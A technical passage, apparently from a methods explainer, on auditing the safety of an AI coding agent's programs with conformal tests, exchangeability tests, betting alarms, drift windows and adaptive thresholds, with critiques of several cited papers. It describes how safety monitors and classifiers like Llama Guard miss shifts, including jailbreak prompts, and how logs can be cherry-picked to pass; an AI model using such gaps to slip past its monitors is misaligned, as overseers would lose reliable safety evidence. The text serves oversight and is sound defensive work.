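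The conformal test can use the same weights, as in the textbook's weighted version of conformal prediction. For independent programs, the test treats the new program as unsafe and adds its weight to both the unsafe weight and the total weight. The log passes if the unsafe weight is then at most a share α of the total. A new program that gets through the filter has a weight of 50, which makes the share 550/10,050, or 5.5 per cent, so the log fails at α = 0.05.

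These weights are reliable because the auditor chose the sampling rates. When someone has to estimate the weights, for example because reviewers picked programs that interested them, the guarantee depends on the estimate. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a cautious alternative: calculating the threshold for every plausible set of weights and using the highest. With safety labels, the log then passes only if it passes under every set. If the auditor considers too many sets of weights plausible, the result becomes useless.

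### Testing the order of the labels

If the company keeps the time of each output, an auditor can check whether the order of the labels looks random. Suppose 20 programs have these labels, from oldest to newest:

0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0

All four unsafe programs are in the second half. A permutation test calculates how likely this is under exchangeability, where all 4,845 ways to place four unsafe programs among 20 positions are equally likely. In 210 of them, all four are in the second half, so the p-value is 210/4,845, or 4.3 per cent. This is modest evidence that the unsafe rate has risen.

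The auditor has to choose what to compare before looking at the labels, because someone who tries several ways of dividing the log and reports the most striking one will often find a pattern in random data. For long logs or more complicated comparisons, a computer can shuffle the labels many times, for example 999, and count how many shuffles are at least as extreme as the real order. The p-value is then that count plus one, divided by 1,000. If the outputs come from sessions, the auditor should shuffle whole sessions, because turns within a session tend to resemble each other.

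A permutation test is designed for a single look at the data, so an auditor who repeats it every day has more chances of a false alarm. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets against exchangeability. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each new label in a way that would break even on average if the labels were exchangeable. If they are exchangeable, the chance that the auditor's total ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks, so reaching £20 is evidence against exchangeability at the 5 per cent level.

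The bets use conformal p-values with random tie-breaking. An unsafe program gets a p-value between 0 and the fraction of programs so far, counting the new one, that are unsafe, and a safe program gets one between that fraction and 1. In the example, the 12th program is the first unsafe one, so its p-value is between 0 and 1/12.

Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, even though the method keeps reusing old labels. They are independent because each p-value depends on which labels came before it but not on their order, so it gives no information about the order that the earlier p-values measured.

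Suppose the auditor ignores the first ten programs and then bets each time that the p-value will be at most 0.25. A win doubles the money and a loss reduces it to two-thirds, so the bet breaks even on average because 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 1. The auditor wins on all four unsafe programs, since the unsafe share never exceeds 0.25. If the auditor loses on all six safe programs, the £1 becomes 2⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about £1.40. The auditor can also win on a safe program if its random number is low enough, and each such win would triple the final amount.

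The martingale therefore gives much weaker evidence than the permutation test on the same 20 labels, partly because it allows checking at any time and partly because ties are broken at random. The bets also tend to lose capital when nothing has changed. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), a paper on detecting when a model needs retraining, notes that its martingales always lose capital on exchangeable data.

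A bet also detects only the kind of change it is designed for. The bet above can detect a rising unsafe rate but would miss a falling one. *Conformal testing* (2021) designs bets for 0/1 sequences in which each outcome depends on the one before, as might happen if an agent copied its last mistake. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) uses a different test for such sequences. According to *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), that test compares how well a model with this kind of dependence fits the labels with how well the best-fitting single unsafe rate does.

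### Changes that the tests miss

A test that finds no change doesn't confirm exchangeability, because unsafe programs are often too rare for a short log to reveal even a large change. Suppose an auditor finds nine unsafe programs in 200 from May and 18 in 200 from June. The unsafe share has doubled, but a permutation test gives a p-value of 5.5 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent cutoff. *Testing exchangeability* adds that no test is certain to detect a single change, however much data follows it. For example, if the model changed after the second program in the log, the two labels from before the change are too few to establish the earlier unsafe rate.

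Some changes leave no trace in the labels:

- Web applications may become more dangerous while scripts become safer, so that the overall unsafe rate stays the same.
- Users may start asking for programs with vulnerabilities that the analyser can't detect. More programs would then be unsafe, but no more would have a label of 1.
- The auditor may shuffle the log or discard the times. Shuffling makes any set of labels exchangeable among themselves, so the tests have nothing left to find, but it doesn't make them exchangeable with next month's.

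Even a perfect test of the log would cover only the past. Even if every label in May came from the same model, with the same settings and users, the provider could still replace the model on 1 June. The auditor therefore needs evidence about future use from outside the log, such as a contract that fixes the model version and a duty to report changes to the settings, tools or filters.

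## How recent should the logs be, and what can be done when behaviour drifts?

A contract can stop the provider from replacing a model without notice, but users' requests will still change a little every week. The auditor therefore has to decide how far back the log should go. A longer log gives a more precise estimate, but its older entries may no longer represent current requests.

If behaviour doesn't drift, there is no reason to discard old entries. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when an auditor adds each new output to the log and recomputes the threshold, the share of exchangeable scores above the threshold approaches α in the long run, or stays below it if many scores tie. If the auditor instead computes the threshold once from a fixed log, the long-run share can settle above or below α, depending on which outputs the log happened to contain.

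### Window length

Suppose the unsafe rate climbs steadily from 2 to 6 per cent over 1,000 labelled programs, and the labels are independent. The auditor wants to estimate the current rate, which is 6 per cent, and can use the last 100 programs, the last 400 or all 1,000.

| | Last 100 | Last 400 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe rate in the window | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Error from staleness | 0.2 points | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
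| Error from chance (one standard error) | 2.3 points | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Typical error from both | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Window passes the conformal test at α = 0.05 | 31% | 40% | 93% |
| Window passes and the next program is unsafe | 1.8% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

The longest window breaks the conformal guarantee, because the last figure should be at most 5 per cent. It also gives a misleadingly precise estimate, since 40 unsafe programs in 1,000 give an exact 95 per cent upper bound of 5.2 per cent on the unsafe rate, which is below the current rate. Six unsafe programs in the last 100 give an upper bound of 11.5 per cent, which is correct but not very informative. Short windows also raise more false alarms. A model with a steady unsafe rate of 2 per cent would fail the test on about 5 per cent of 100-program windows, but almost never on a 1,000-program window.

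The best compromise in this example is about 400 programs. If the unsafe rate p changes by s per program, a window of w programs is out of date by about sw/2, and chance adds a variance of p(1 − p)/w. The sum of the squared staleness and the variance is smallest when

w = ∛( 2p(1 − p)/s² )

Here s is 0.00004, so w is about 400. Drift that is eight times slower would make the best window four times as long.

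An auditor rarely knows s in advance, but the formula also shows how labelling faster reduces the error. If the company labels eight times as many programs a week, the best window has four times as many entries but covers half as much time, and the typical error halves. A small α limits how short the window can be. At α = 0.001 the window needs at least 999 entries, so an auditor who labels 200 programs a month has to go back five months.

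### Zhang and Kang's online method

Zhang and Kang propose a sliding window for agents whose behaviour changes over time. After each interaction t, their method takes the 1 − α quantile qₜ of the last w risks and smooths it:

R̂ₜ = (1 − β) R̂ₜ₋₁ + β qₜ

With w = 100, β = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the reported results for Claude Code's programs are an unsafe rate of 14.3 per cent, a smoothed bound of 0.158 and coverage of 93.7 per cent.

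The bound can't be right if the risks are safety labels. The quantile of 100 labels is 1 if at least six are unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the labels are independent and about 14 per cent are unsafe, 99.7 per cent of windows contain at least six unsafe labels, so the smoothed value would approach 1 and stay there. It could average 0.158 only if the unsafe rate were below 4 per cent.

| True unsafe rate | Average smoothed value |
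|---|---|
| 2% | 0.015 |
| 4% | 0.21 |
| 6% | 0.56 |
| 14.2% | 0.997 |

With safety labels, the smoothed value is the recent share of windows with at least six unsafe programs. It isn't an upper bound on the unsafe rate, since at a true rate of 2 per cent it averages 1.5 per cent. It could serve as a crude alarm, because it rises steeply as the unsafe rate passes 5 per cent.

The results for the web agent have the same problem. Zhang and Kang report a bound of 0.106 that rose by 0.02 to 0.03 in risky periods. But a single window with a quantile of 1 would raise the smoothed value from 0.106 to 0.285.

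They also claim that, under a condition called β-mixing, coverage falls short of its target by an amount of order φ(w), where φ(w) measures how strongly outcomes w steps apart depend on each other. This can't be the whole shortfall, because the threshold formula lacks the n+1 correction. For independent outcomes φ is zero, yet the 95th smallest of 100 continuous scores covers a new one with probability 95/101, or 94.1 per cent, rather than 95 per cent.

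For this claim they cite "Conformal Prediction for Time Series", which they attribute to Xu, Fannjiang, Bates, Jordan and Candès. The paper of that name is by Xu and Xie (2020) and has different results. It puts intervals around forecasts of a numerical series, and it assumes that the forecast errors have a continuous distribution, so it doesn't cover safety labels. Its bound depends on how many past errors are available and how good the forecasts are. Even when the errors are independent, the bound includes a term of √(log(16T)/T) for the possible gap between the observed and true error distributions, where T is the number of past errors. With T = 100 this term is 27 percentage points, far too much for a 5 per cent target.

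*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, describes Xu and Xie's coverage guarantee as approximate and asymptotic. It says the guarantee assumes that dependence between errors fades quickly and that their distribution stays the same over time. The second assumption excludes drift, so the theory doesn't support using a sliding window when behaviour is changing.

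### Weights fixed in advance

Instead of dropping old entries at a cut-off date, an auditor can let them count for less. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each log entry a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before anyone sees the labels. The new output has weight 1 and counts as unsafe. For safety labels sᵢ, the log passes if

(Σ wᵢsᵢ + 1)/(Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α

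The weighted conformal test reduces to the ordinary one when every log entry has weight 1. It becomes a sliding window when recent entries have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.

Their theorem limits how much drift can cost. For independent labels, where entry i had unsafe probability pᵢ and the new output has probability p, it implies

Pr(the log passes and the next output is unsafe) ≤ α + 2 Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − p| / (Σ wᵢ + 1)

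The extra term is twice the weighted average distance between the old unsafe rates and the current one. If the outputs are exchangeable, the general version of this term is zero, so the choice of weights does not reduce validity.

A common choice is to set the weight wᵢ to ρ raised to the entry's age. With ρ = 0.99, the newest entry has a weight of 0.99 and one that is 100 programs old has 0.37. In the example with a rise from 2 to 6 per cent, this weighting makes the extra term at most 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 4 points when all 1,000 programs count equally. After a sudden jump of 4 points in the unsafe rate, the extra term is at most 8 points at first, below 3 after 100 programs and about 1 after 200.

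These weights give about the same precision and staleness as a plain window of 200 programs, but they add up to only 99, so the test can't pass at any α below 1 per cent, however long the log is. The bound also depends on the size of the drift, which the auditor doesn't know. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the drift is usually enough for choosing weights, but a company that wants to print a number on a certificate has to assume a maximum speed of drift.

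Barber and colleagues tested ρ = 0.99 with prediction intervals that should contain 90 per cent of outcomes. With gradual drift in simulated data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8 per cent and the weighted version 88.8 per cent. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, the weights raised coverage from 85.2 to 89.0 per cent and made the intervals about 7 per cent wider. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends this kind of weighting to conformal risk control, so the weights can also help set the cut-off on a risk score.

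### Weights estimated from the data

Density-ratio weighting corrects for a change in what users ask for. Each entry's weight is the current frequency of that kind of request divided by its frequency in the log. If web applications grow from 10 to 40 per cent of requests, each logged web application gets a weight of 4 and each data script a weight of 60/90, or 2/3. Suppose a log of 200 has 180 scripts and 20 web applications, with four unsafe programs of each kind. The weighted unsafe rate is

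(4 × 2/3 + 4 × 4)/(180 × 2/3 + 20 × 4) = 18.7/200 = 9.3%

compared with 4 per cent unweighted.

This weighting works if the unsafe rate for each kind of request has stayed the same and the weights are accurate. If the weights are wrong, it has no guarantee even when nothing has changed, a case in which fixed weights keep theirs. Weights based on counts of a few kinds of request are fairly reliable. Weights are more likely to be wrong when a statistical model estimates them from embeddings, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text.

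Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that such weighting can fail without any visible sign. The experiments tested four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. After the prompts changed, Leong estimated the weights using a logistic regression that distinguished old prompt embeddings from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new prompts perfectly. Every old prompt then received the minimum weight of 0.1, so they all counted equally, as they would have without weighting.

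Coverage for the classifier Llama Guard had fallen from 89 to 54 per cent on a set of real jailbreak prompts, against a target of 90, and the weighting recovered only 2 points. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, still made the weighting look successful. It falls when a few entries dominate, but here it was 300 out of a possible 300.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard and 89.5 per cent for another classifier, ShieldGemma. Leong tested the compression only on the jailbreak prompts. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so this change in prompts violated the assumption behind density-ratio weighting. Coverage may therefore not recover in the same way under other changes.

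Old data can still be relevant even when the regression separates them perfectly from new data. In a check with no change in behaviour, the regression for one classifier separated two randomly chosen groups of old prompts with 94 per cent accuracy on the prompts it was fitted to, but did little better than chance on other prompts. An auditor who uses estimated weights should therefore test the regression on held-out programs and check the weights, because if they are all equal just after an alarm, something has gone wrong.

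### Moving the cut-off after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't try to measure the drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level α that the method uses each time an outcome arrives:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded its threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. When a score exceeds its threshold, αₜ falls, which makes the next threshold more cautious. Otherwise, the next threshold becomes slightly less cautious.

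The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. After T outcomes, the share of exceedances differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT)

The proof uses the sum of the updates to αₜ, which equals γ times the gap between the expected and actual number of exceedances. This sum is bounded because αₜ can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If αₜ falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and no score exceeds it, so the next update raises αₜ, and if αₜ goes above 1, every score exceeds the threshold and the next update lowers it.

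Convergence is slow. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, and α = α₁ = 0.05, the bound is 191/T, which takes about 19,000 programs to fall to one percentage point. A larger γ speeds up convergence but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

Safety labels cause a further problem because the threshold can still only be 0 or 1 in normal operation. At an unsafe rate of 14.2 per cent, the method would reach its 5 per cent target by setting the threshold to 0 for about 35 per cent of programs and to 1 for the rest. At an unsafe rate of 2 per cent, it would eventually have to count safe programs as exceedances to reach the same target. Both patterns satisfy the guarantee, but neither is useful for judging safety.

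The idea is more useful for the cut-off λ on a graded risk score, where the company accepts programs that score below λ. The update becomes

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the company accepted program t and it was unsafe. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, each accepted unsafe program lowers the cut-off by 0.0098, and every other program raises it by 0.0002. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the cut-off starts at 0.5, the same argument shows that accepted unsafe programs make up at most 2 per cent of all programs plus 51/T. That is 7.1 per cent after 1,000 programs and 2.5 per cent after 10,000.

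A guarantee on the long-run average also allows bad periods. If every program after an update were unsafe but had a risk score near 0, the company would accept about 50 of them before the cut-off fell far enough to reject the rest. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and drops several assumptions behind an earlier result of this kind, including that the size of the shift is known. However, these can be read as bounds on coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the level αₜ, and with safety labels it changes in jumps.

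A constant step size keeps the threshold moving even when nothing drifts. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when this is avoidable. Suppose a perfect threshold lets through unsafe programs at a rate of exactly 2 per cent. In 10,000 programs, the count would average 200 but vary by about 14 either way by chance. A rule that keeps the count much closer to 200 has to move the threshold away from its correct value, tightening it after bad luck and loosening it after good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma prove that, up to a constant factor, limits on the average do not reduce accuracy on stable data if they allow deviations at least as large as the chance variation in the average, which shrinks like 1/√T over T programs. Tighter limits do reduce it. Their remedy is to run ordinary split conformal prediction and override it only when the count is about to leave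 the permitted range. The result is for continuous scores, so it suits a risk score better than a safety label.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

Adaptive thresholds seem to cope much better with slow drift than with a new kind of task. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested both kinds of change on language models that extracted information or answered questions, using thresholds to withhold unreliable outputs.

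To test the effect of gradual change, Varun Kotte, who wrote the paper, kept datasets in their original order, set thresholds on the earlier items and tested them on the later ones. Fixed thresholds missed the risk target in 15 of 25 settings, and adaptive ones missed it in one. When Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common, fixed thresholds missed the target in up to 56 per cent of settings and adaptive ones in fewer than 12 per cent.

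To test abrupt change, Kotte set the thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The target was an error rate of at most 10 per cent among released outputs. Fixed thresholds missed this target on 14 of 16 transfers, and so did adaptive ones at all seven step sizes. The models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40 and 84 per cent, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs. The few runs that met the target withheld nearly all outputs.

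The adaptive results may be unreliable. The paper's system releases outputs that score above the threshold, but its printed update rule lowers the threshold after an error, which would release more outputs. That may be a misprint, since the improvement under gradual change suggests that the code moved the threshold in the right direction. If the code did follow the printed rule, the 14 failures are weak evidence about adaptive conformal inference as Gibbs and Candès designed it.

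A third method met the target on all 16 transfers. It releases an output only while a running test shows that the error rate among released outputs is acceptable. On easier tasks it still released between 65 and 97 per cent of outputs. But it requires the outcome for every output, including those it withholds. Kotte proves that if outcomes are known only for released outputs, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the target under arbitrary change. Once a system in that position has withheld everything, the only way to check whether it is safe to resume is to risk releasing an output. Many applications can't avoid this problem, but in a coding audit the company can run the withheld programs in a sandbox and label them.

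### An alarm on the unsafe rate

An auditor may prefer to leave the threshold alone and ask for a warning when the unsafe rate gets too high. An ordinary confidence bound isn't valid for daily checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a lower bound Lₜ that holds at every time at once:

Pr(Lₜ is ever above the true average risk so far) ≤ δ

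The alarm sounds when Lₜ exceeds a limit, which can be a fixed value, such as 5 per cent, or an upper bound on the risk before deployment plus a tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the limit, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most δ. The labels must be independent, but the unsafe rate may drift. Unlike a test of exchangeability, this alarm does not respond to harmless changes, which Podkopaev and Ramdas consider its main advantage.

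An auditor can adapt the bets against exchangeability to give a simple alarm of this type. For a limit of 5 per cent, the auditor starts with the imaginary £1, doubles it after each unsafe program and multiplies it by 0.947 after each safe one. These bets break even on average when exactly 5 per cent of programs are unsafe. The alarm again sounds at £20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

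| True unsafe rate from the start | Programs before the alarm, on average |
|---|---|
| 14.2% | about 60 |
| 10% | about 160 |
| 8% | about 570 |
| 6% | usually no alarm |

Smaller bets can detect a rate of 6 per cent, but even the best fixed bet takes about 3,000 programs to do so. A few hundred programs without an alarm are therefore weak evidence that the rate is below 5 per cent.

A long safe period can also delay the alarm. If the unsafe rate is 2 per cent for 1,000 programs and then jumps to 8 per cent, the average since the start stays below 5 per cent for another 1,000 programs. The betting test is delayed even more, because the bettor has lost almost all of the original £1 by the time the rate jumps. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This reacts faster but will eventually produce a false alarm, so the auditor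 should ask how long that takes on average. A simpler compromise is to restart once a month and split δ equally among the tests. With 12 tests and δ = 0.05 for the year, the bettor must reach £240 in one test to raise an alarm, and an unsafe rate of 10 per cent takes about 280 programs to detect instead of 160.

### Alarms without labels

Some monitors track the risk scores or the requests instead of the labels. They can detect a change before any labels arrive, but they can't show whether programs have become less safe.

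Leong measured how quickly such a monitor responds. Like Perspt's check for stale calibration, the monitor compared a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set of the same size and raised an alarm when the distributions differed too much. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. The monitor detected the change in 86.8 per cent of 800 runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

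The monitor never missed a change completely. Its only failures were alarms that came too early or on the unchanged stream. But these changes were easy to detect, because mostly harmful prompts replaced the harmless ones all at once. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, 20 per cent of it had to change for the monitor to detect this at least 80 per cent of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4 per cent of the traffic, but took about 930 prompts.

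Ordinary variety in the traffic also set off the alarm. When Leong replaced the harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. A company should therefore set the alarm level using its own traffic and treat an alarm as a reason to label more programs, not as proof of harm.

### When to recalibrate and when to discard the log

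The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to do with the log |
|---|---|
| New model version, or new tools for the agent | Start a new log |
| New labelling rule | Relabel the stored programs |
| Different mix of tasks, same unsafe rate for each | Keep the log and reweight it |
| Slow drift | Use a window or decaying weights |
| Alarm on the unsafe rate, cause unknown | Suspend the certificate and label a fresh random sample |

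A new log realistically needs a few hundred entries. The company can avoid a gap by first sending a small random share of requests to the new model version, labelling a few hundred of the programs it writes, and switching over only if they pass.

If nothing seems to have changed, the auditor can recalibrate on a fixed schedule. Before anyone sees the labels, the certificate should state the schedule, the window length and the permitted reasons for discarding a log. Otherwise the company can discard logs until one passes. A model with a 6 per cent unsafe rate passes the conformal test on a log of 200 23 per cent of the time, but over five independent logs it has a 74 per cent chance of passing at least once.

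### While labels are late

An expert may take weeks to label a program, and a vulnerability may stay hidden for months, so the labelled logs in any window are older than they would be without the delay. In the example where the rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent, a delay of 500 programs adds 2 percentage points to the error, whatever the window length. The auditor can raise the upper bound to allow for this, but only by assuming a maximum speed of drift. It is usually better to label a small random sample quickly with sandbox tests and leave expert review for later.

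Unlabelled programs must not be counted as safe. With the adaptive cut-off described above, counting 1,000 of them as safe would raise λ from 0.5 to 0.7 without any evidence that they are safe. The company should freeze the cut-off until labels arrive, or lower it if a label-free monitor raises an alarm.

Sequential alarms remain valid when labels are processed in late batches, as long as the batching doesn't depend on the outcomes, but the warning comes later. Crashes often come to light within minutes and vulnerabilities much later, so the first labels to arrive may overstate the risk of crashes and understate the risk of vulnerabilities. The auditor can avoid this by adding each week's sampled programs to the log only once all of them have labels.
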